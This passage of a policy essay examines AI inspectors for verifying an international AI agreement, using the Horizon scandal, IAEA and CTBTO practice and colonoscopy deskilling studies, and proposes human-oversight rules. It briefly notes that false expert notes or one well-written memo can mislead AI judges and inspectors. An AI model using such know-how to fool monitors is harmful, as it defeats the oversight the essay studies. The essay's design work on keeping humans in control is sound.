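The law of evidence in England and Wales made this easier. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not.

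A subpostmaster could seldom produce that evidence, because the records of Horizon's faults belonged to the Post Office and the system's supplier, Fujitsu. Seema Misra's lawyers challenged Horizon at her trial in 2010 and had their own expert, but the Post Office had not disclosed all the relevant information about the system's faults. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her conviction was among the 39 that the Court of Appeal quashed.

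A governing board could easily adopt the same presumption about an AI inspector, particularly one with good test results. But if real wrongdoing is rarer than the system's mistakes, the system can be right about nearly every record and still be wrong in most cases that reach a court, as in the example with 10,095 flags.

From January to April 2025, Britain's Ministry of Justice took evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. It suggested that any reform exclude routine evidence, such as text messages and breathalyser readings. The same distinction would matter in AI inspection. A log of when the chief scientist opened a file resembles routine evidence, but a finding that she did not really decide comes from complex software that the accused company can't examine.

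A treaty could reverse the presumption for findings of the second kind. Before the board relied on one, the inspector's operator would have to disclose the known faults, the seeded-test results for similar cases and any earlier findings that people had overturned. This would put the burden on the operator, which holds the information. Company A would still have to answer the evidence, but it would not first have to prove that a machine it had never seen was defective.

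### When a board judges and when it ratifies

The Horizon trials show that a formal hearing, even one with judges, juries and defence lawyers, does not guarantee that anyone tests a machine's output. In 2025 the IAEA's Board had several practical advantages that those courts lacked and that a board overseeing an AI inspector might also lack.

Twelve days is a short time to study a 22-page report with such serious consequences, but the Board already knew the case. It had passed five resolutions on Iran's cooperation since 2020, and its members had followed the same questions for years. A board that received a new AI finding about an unfamiliar company every week would have to start from the beginning each time, and would be more likely to accept the inspector's account.

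Members can also draw on their governments' nuclear specialists, and some can use their intelligence services to check the agency's claims. On an AI board, the United States and China could supply comparable expertise. A small state might have nobody who understands how a developer approves a training run, so it would have to rely on the inspector or follow an ally. A permanent technical staff that works for the board and has no part in running the inspector would help those members most.

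Experts can do little without evidence, as Misra's trial showed. In 2024, the Board could ask for a new assessment and specify what it should cover. If an AI inspector had erased its memory, a board could ask for nothing more about the same inspection. Like the banks in the SCHUFA case, the board might be unable to explain its own decision. The parties could avoid this by keeping the records under seal until the time for a challenge had passed, so that the board could order a second inspection with different questions.

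The remaining factor is how much disagreeing hurts a member politically. In June 2025, 16 of the Board's 35 members did not vote for the resolution, so the harm was evidently bearable. Some of them may have been siding with allies rather than doubting the report. If the finding had come from a machine that most governments regarded as neutral, a member who voted against it would have had to explain why the machine was wrong or why its finding should not matter, while a member who confirmed it would not have had to explain anything.

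A verdict can also contain evidence of judgment. The IAEA's later summary of the May 2025 report lists unresolved issues and the assurance that the agency could not give. The Board added the legal classification, put off the formal report to the Security Council and supported further talks. A board that only repeats an AI inspector's finding of "breach" and applies a penalty from a schedule adds no judgment in that case, although its members may have exercised judgment when they wrote the schedule. What a board adds is a less useful sign when the right verdict is simply to confirm the finding.

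### The case for a neutral machine

Defenders of AI inspection can use this argument in its favor. Boards consist of governments, which protect their friends and accuse their rivals. On this view, human verifiers lose some authority they would otherwise have abused, because a board that finds it difficult to disagree with a machine is less able to clear a guilty ally or condemn an innocent opponent.

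The Iran case offers some support for this. Iran complained that the May report departed from the Director General's "putatively impartial mandate" and came from a politicised process. Grossi was running for UN secretary-general, and acknowledged in October 2025 that some people suspected candidates of trying to please certain countries. He dismissed the suspicion, but an AI inspector would not attract it, because it has no career to advance.

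Since the parties can rerun a machine on altered files, they could give it the same approval file twice, once under A's name and once under B's, and see whether the finding changed. If the finding stayed the same, a board that condemned A and cleared B on similar facts would have to justify the difference publicly.

But an AI inspector can restrain a board only if governments believe it is neutral, and the Mosaic dispute shows how quickly that belief can fail. Critics cited Palantir's military contracts and its founders' views on Iran as reasons to distrust the agency, rather than treating the company's software as a safeguard against political bias. Similar worries existed before the war. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that the Non-Aligned group of states, which includes Brazil and India, considered the agency's "integrity and credibility" at stake as its surveillance tools expanded. An inspector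 built on an American or Chinese model would face the same suspicion from the other country.

Even a machine that ignored names could treat some parties unfairly because of the records they provide. President Trump proposed an "AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the Biological Weapons Convention in September 2025. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* warns that such a system might flag open states too often and monitor secretive ones too little. In one recent year, 113 states submitted the convention's voluntary reports, but 74 restricted theirs, so an AI system trained only on the public reports would learn from the other 39.

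The Georgetown article concludes that AI should support people who assess compliance and should never be an "automated arbiter". Under its proposal, a flag would lead to a notification with explicit reasons, then time for a written reply, then consultations between states if questions remained. This process would have helped many people in Michigan, where the system ruled that claimants had committed fraud when they did not answer a questionnaire in time.

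Part of the article's argument applies only to the convention, which has never had a verification system. States have not agreed to let anyone issue binding findings about them, so an AI system could not gain that power simply by being accurate. The parties to a new AI agreement could choose to allow binding findings.

Defenders of neutral machines rightly point out that the support-only rule, which protects a company from automatic condemnation, does not stop a board from ignoring a sound finding against a powerful member's company. Making the machine's finding binding would solve that problem, but it would also remove the board's power to correct the machine's mistakes.

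A less drastic remedy is to publish the inspector's factual findings, as far as secrecy allows, and require the board to give written reasons for every verdict. A board that cleared a company despite the finding would have to identify the fact it rejected or explain why the breach was too minor to count, and one that confirmed the finding would have to explain what convinced it beyond the inspector's accuracy. Agreeing with the inspector would then take as much work as disagreeing, and other governments could compare the board's reasons across companies.

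## Keeping people able to decide

A duty to give written reasons works only while someone can still read a company's records and form an opinion without the machine. An inspectorate could lose that ability without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose it starts with 40 people who have spent years reading approval files and messages. Once it adopts an AI inspector, they read only what the machine flags. A few years later, a budget committee notices that ten people could handle the flags and cuts the other 30 posts. The recruits who eventually replace those ten never work through unsorted records. If the AI inspector then fails a test, or one party stops trusting the company that built it, the inspectorate can't suspend it because nobody on staff can do the work without it.

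The checks on the machine would weaken too. Experts need to know what real approvals look like to plant realistic breaches in a seeded test, and reviewers need the same knowledge to recognise a wrong finding. Both groups learn much of it from ordinary records, which they no longer see because of the filter. Euratom's video tool has a similar weakness, because the inspectors who train it will know less about the events it discards if they have watched only the ones it selects.

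### Skill loss among Polish endoscopists

The best measurement of such a loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. The tool then switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

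In the three months before the AI tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. Detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and exposure to AI still predicted lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

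Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI tool pay less attention, and feel less responsible, when they work without it. Three months is probably too short for the doctors to have forgotten how to find adenomas.

The study was observational, however, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could explain part of the drop. Even with the tool switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, no better than their rate before it arrived. That would be surprising if the only problem were carelessness on days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that earlier trials overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whom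 AI had already made less careful.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from the starting rate. The figures for experienced doctors make a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely but do not rule out a smaller one.

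The timing may explain the difference. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the tool. If so, an inspectorate that had to switch off its AI inspector might recover fairly quickly, provided it still employed people who had once done the work by hand. Its inspectors might perform worst during brief periods without the AI, when they expected to have it back soon.

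In a three-year Japanese study, doctors' unaided detection also did not decline. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, notes that doctors working without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those working with it. The letter suggests that the tool may distract doctors with trivial growths. An AI inspector could similarly distract human verifiers with hundreds of late signatures, so that they never read a nominal approval with perfect paperwork.

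The evidence for skill loss is thin. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. But the medical studies may understate the danger to an inspectorate. A doctor with an AI tool still steers the camera and looks at the whole bowel, while an inspector who relies on an AI filter never opens most of the records. The Polish centres could also switch the tool off every other day because they had kept all their doctors, and an inspectorate that had cut its staff might not be able to do that.

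### The test-ban data centre

The CTBTO, an inspectorate in Vienna, has combined software with human analysts for more than 25 years. It is the preparatory organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty has not entered into force, but the CTBTO already runs a worldwide monitoring network. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. Some stations record tremors in the ground or sound waves in the ocean and the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

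Software at the organisation's International Data Centre works out which tremors and sounds could have come from the same event. It drafts a list of events within an hour and improved lists after four and six hours. According to *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, by Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, analysts review the third list, correcting the timing of signals, adding signals that the software missed and rejecting events that it assembled from unrelated signals. They then search for missing events, and finally check each event's location and measurements. Events that enough stations recorded go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which the organisation sends to states.

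From June 1999 to May 2023, the software listed about 1.27 million events, about 145 a day. Analysts saved 945,000 events, of which 760,000 met the stricter standard for the reviewed bulletin. These totals don't show how many of the software's events the analysts rejected, because the analysts also added events of their own.

Ali and Alamneh found in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* that the search for missed events supplies about 17% of the reviewed bulletin. If that share held for the whole period, analysts added nearly 130,000 events that the automatic list had missed. Most of the missed events were below magnitude 4, and many were in regions with a lot of background noise.

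None of them is known to have been a nuclear test, and the standard software detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. But a state that wanted to hide a test would try to make it small and might choose a noisy region, and those are the conditions in which the software is weakest. An AI inspectorate that reviewed only what its software flagged would miss its equivalent of that 17% and would not know how much it was missing.

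### How NET-VISA helps the analysts

One of the analysts' search tools is NET-VISA, a machine-learning program that proposes possible events. It scores each event by dividing the probability that the stations would have recorded these signals if the event had happened by the probability that they would have recorded them if it had not. The program discards events that score below one.

Analysts see NET-VISA's extra suggestions only after they have finished reviewing the standard list. In an early test, two analysts ran the program on three days of data that their colleagues had already analysed, and it proposed 116 further events. The analysts accepted 42 that their colleagues had missed, six of which were large enough for the reviewed bulletin. They rejected the other 74, nearly two-thirds of the proposals, which would otherwise have become errors.

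The program's estimates also consider where earthquakes usually happen, which raised the concern that it might overlook an explosion in a quiet area. Its designers gave every location some probability and checked the effect on North Korea's 2013 test. The unusual location took only about 13 points off a total score of more than 800. The same deduction would matter more for a faint signal, which would score lower to begin with. An AI inspector trained on past breaches could have the same bias against a company or a kind of breach with no history.

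NET-VISA also depends on the analysts because every week it uses the last 60 days of events they have reviewed to relearn how signals behave. If they began to accept its suggestions without checking them, the program would learn from its own mistakes as if they were correct.

### Who judges a suspicious event

Governments, not the data centre, decide whether a state has broken the treaty. CTBTO's web page on the centre says full access to the data helps a country exercise "its prerogative to make the final judgement" about a suspicious event. A government that distrusts the bulletin can have its own seismologists analyse the original signals. Many states have few such experts, so the organisation trains analysts and helps set up national data centres, including two new ones in 2025.

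Even an accurate bulletin may not be enough for a verdict. In Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, CTBTO head Robert Floyd says final confirmation must come from what inspectors find on the ground. They can't do these inspections until the treaty enters into force.

This arrangement protects people's authority over the finding and the verdict well. It partly protects their authority over the filtering, because analysts look for signals the software missed. But they don't examine every hour of every recording, so a signal that both they and the software missed would go unnoticed unless a state found it.

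Keeping people able to decide requires a permanent team of analysts. Qorbani and colleagues report that the number of events has grown much faster than the team, that at least 20% of the workload exceeds its capacity, and that it often needs two outside helpers. In late 2025 the member states froze the organisation's budget for 2026 and 2027, with no increase for inflation. If the workload keeps growing, managers could save the most time by cutting the search for missed events. The bulletin would still appear on schedule, and nobody would see which events were missing.

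Human review is also slow. Analysts currently aim to finish the reviewed bulletin within ten days, and would aim for two once the treaty is in force. Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) note in *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* that the automatic lists would be the first product to show a suspicious explosion. A government that had to respond the same day would be relying on software and any experts of its own.

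An AI inspectorate could copy much of this. Its 10,100 flags a year would come to about 28 a day, far fewer than the events the test-ban analysts review, although each flag would take longer. Sharing the data as openly would be difficult, because a company's messages may contain its best research, while seismic recordings reveal little that a state wants to hide from other members.

### Human inspectors inside the companies

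One proposal gives up most of that secrecy. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) calls for "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. They could also question employees and examine the hardware. One restriction they might enforce would bar AI systems from starting training runs or authorising deployments, which is close to the example rule.

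AI would still do much of the reading. Inspectors could have the company's own agents, or outside AI systems they trust, search the records for possible violations, and would then investigate these leads themselves. An inspector who doubted a lead could open the original messages, ask the chief scientist about them and talk to the staff who prepared the recommendation. The board might still see only a summary, but its advisers would have read the evidence.

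Whole-lab inspection therefore does more than a sealed processor to keep people in charge of gathering evidence and making the finding. It does less to keep them in charge of the filtering, since inspectors can't read everything they have access to. Using the company's own agents for the search would be especially risky, because the company would then supply the system that chose the leads in its own inspection. An outside system avoids that conflict but can still miss things.

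The main drawback is that inspection would expose trade secrets to a rival state. An inspector would have immediate and lawful access, whereas theft takes time, may fail and rarely yields everything. This weakens the argument in AI Frontiers that inspection would change little because staff move between companies and states can already steal secrets through spies and cyberattacks. The inspectors' accounts would also attract hackers from other countries. A government that believed its companies were ahead would have good reason to refuse inspection.

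AI Frontiers also claims that the plan needs no new technology. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, are more cautious about what auditors can establish. They define four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Their auditors would be independent firms working under stricter secrecy, so the comparison is not exact. Still, a chief scientist and her staff could agree in person to keep certain things out of the records, and full access to the records would not reveal the agreement.

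### What fully human inspection would cost

The surest way to avoid delegating authority to a machine is to have people do the inspection themselves. In the example with 10 million records, spending two minutes on each would take about 333,000 hours a year. If each inspector works 1,800 hours a year, that would require 185 inspectors, or about 200 people including supervision and training. The table compares this with smaller tasks, assuming 50 large training runs a year.

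| What people read | Time for each | Hours a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million records | 2 minutes | 333,000 | 185 |
| All 10 million records | 10 minutes | 1.7 million | 926 |
| The 10,100 flags | 1 hour | 10,100 | 6 |
| The approval files for 50 large runs | 40 hours | 2,000 | 1 |

If an inspector cost $250,000 a year, a staff of 200 would cost $50 million. States and companies that spend many billions on AI could pay that. The greater difficulty is that inspectors might rarely find a breach. Each would read about 54,000 records a year. If there were 100 breaches among 10 million records, an inspector would come across one roughly every two years. The Polish doctors, by comparison, found an adenoma in about one patient in four. It is hard to stay alert for something so rare, especially when reading a record every two minutes.

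Dividing the work among 185 people would also separate records that reveal a breach only when read together, such as an approval, the recommendation behind it and the scientist's calendar. And 200 people would remember the companies' secrets.

The price also depends on the agreement covering only 10 million records. Anthropic's AI agents alone seem to produce more transcripts than that every week, and no staff of a realistic size could read them.

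Fully human inspection prevents AI from influencing any step, but it may find fewer breaches than an AI filter would. It makes most sense for the approval files, which one or two people could read carefully. The four rules below explain how to use AI for the rest without letting it decide too much.

### A machine that may flag but never clear

Under the first rule, the AI inspector can bring a record to people's attention, but the absence of a flag has no official meaning. The board could state that human inspectors had read certain files and found no breach, but it could not declare a company compliant solely because the AI had flagged nothing. NET-VISA works much like this, since its suggestions add events to the analysts' work and never remove any.

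This rule prevents a machine from deciding the verdict of compliance without anyone noticing. Applied strictly, it takes as much human work as fully human inspection, because only people could clear the other 9.99 million records. A looser version leaves those records unread and requires the board to admit it.

Even under the looser version, only people could dismiss a flag, so the inspectorate could not use a second AI system to remove false findings before review. Its reviewers would spend nearly all their time on records that show no violation, and managers would be tempted to raise the threshold for flagging.

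The rule could also fail through habit. After several years without a confirmed breach, a company would expect governments to treat it as compliant, and they probably would, whatever the board's formal wording. Publishing the number of unflagged records that people had actually read would make it harder to forget that finding no breach doesn't establish compliance.

### Two inspectors from rival sides

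The parties could instead each bring an AI inspector and have people settle disagreements between the inspectors, so neither side would have to trust the other's model. The more often the two inspectors make the same mistakes, the less this protects the finding.

Let e be the chance that either inspector makes a certain kind of error on a record, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both always err on the same records. The chance that both make the error is

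e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

The table applies this formula to the 10 million records. Each inspector misses 5% of the 100 breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of the compliant records.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Breaches both miss | Innocent records both flag | Share of joint flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 1 | 5 | 10,000 | 1% |

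If their errors were unrelated, two machine inspectors would do much better than one. They would jointly miss one breach every four years, and nine out of ten records that both flagged would be real breaches. But if their errors had a correlation of even 0.1, only 8% of the records that both flagged would be real breaches. If people reviewed only the records on which the machines disagreed, about 1,000 false accusations would stand. People should therefore also review the records that both machines flag.

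Some correlation is likely because developers train their models on much of the same public text, and some models learn from the output of others or start from the same open-weight model. Inspectors from different developers may also share weaknesses. False expert notes swayed all four AI judges that Brown and colleagues tested, and longer accounts made all three open-weight models in the restaurant study harsher. A company might therefore need only one well-written memo to mislead both sides' inspectors.

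The number of disagreements would be a poor guide to this danger. Inspectors with unrelated errors would disagree on about 20,000 records a year, enough to occupy eleven people at an hour per record. If their errors were identical, they would never disagree, and a board could easily mistake that for accuracy. A seeded test can distinguish the two cases. If experts planted 300 breaches, fewer than one, on average, would get past both inspectors if their errors were unrelated. If eight got past both, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.5.

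Rival inspectors could also disagree because each side had built a model that excused its own companies. Every serious case might then go to people, who would need access to the secret records and a way to break a tie between their governments. Using machines was supposed to avoid both problems. A different kind of check, such as interviews or chip power readings, might add more than a second language model because it would be less likely to fail in the same way as the first.

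### Fully human inspections chosen at random

A third rule would have people inspect some sites without AI help. Suppose the agreement covers 50 sites with 200,000 records each, and the inspectorate picks five sites a year at random. At two minutes a record, checking every record at those five sites would take about 33,000 hours a year, the work of 19 inspectors. Each site would have a 10% chance of being picked in a given year and a 41% chance of being picked at least once in five years.

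This provides a check on the filtering, because people would read records that the AI inspector had not flagged. Reading all of one site's records also has an advantage over reading the same number of scattered records, because one team could connect the approval, the recommendation and the calendar. Afterwards, the inspectorate could compare the breaches people found with the AI inspector's flags for the same site.

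The comparison would be imprecise. Five sites would contain about ten breaches on average. Even if the people found all ten and the machine had flagged every one, the machine's true catch rate could be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence. People would also miss some breaches, so a site that both the people and the machine declared clean might still contain one.

The greater benefit is probably that the inspectorate would keep 19 people who could work without the machine. They would need to work without it for long enough to stop expecting its help. The Polish doctors worked with and without AI in the same weeks, and they got worse at detection without it. Inspectors could spend several months at a time on human inspections, with breaches planted in the records to measure whether their skill was declining.

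The rule could fail if the draw covered the wrong places. Only a few companies carry out the largest training runs, and their leaders may approve all of these runs at headquarters. If the inspectorate drew from a list of forty data centres and ten offices, most draws would miss the people who decide. It could draw from the approvals instead and trace each one through its records. It should also make the draw after companies have handed over their records, so that nobody could tidy the chosen files.

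### A mandate that lapses unless the parties renew it

The last rule would give the AI inspector a mandate of, say, two years, after which it could not be used unless the parties agreed to continue. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for individual audit findings, which would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer held. The inspector's mandate could likewise lapse early if the inspector failed a seeded test or its developer replaced the model.

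A deadline protects people's ability to decide whether to delegate, because supporters of the machine have to make the case for keeping it. Otherwise, a party that had lost confidence in the machine would have to persuade the others to remove it. The drawbacks are a new negotiation every two years and uncertainty for the companies and staff who have to prepare for either result.

The agreement should have human inspectors take over if the parties don't agree to renew the mandate, with the same rights of access and a narrower task, such as reading every approval file for a large run. If inspection simply stopped, a state whose companies were breaking the rule could escape scrutiny by refusing to renew. The other parties would foresee this and might renew a bad inspector to avoid having none.

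That fallback has to exist before the parties need it. An inspectorate that had kept a human team for random inspections could switch the AI inspector off for one month before each renewal and have the team do its work. The parties would learn which checks people could still carry out, how many planted breaches they found and how large a backlog built up. If the team did badly, the parties could hire and train more inspectors before the machine's mandate expired.
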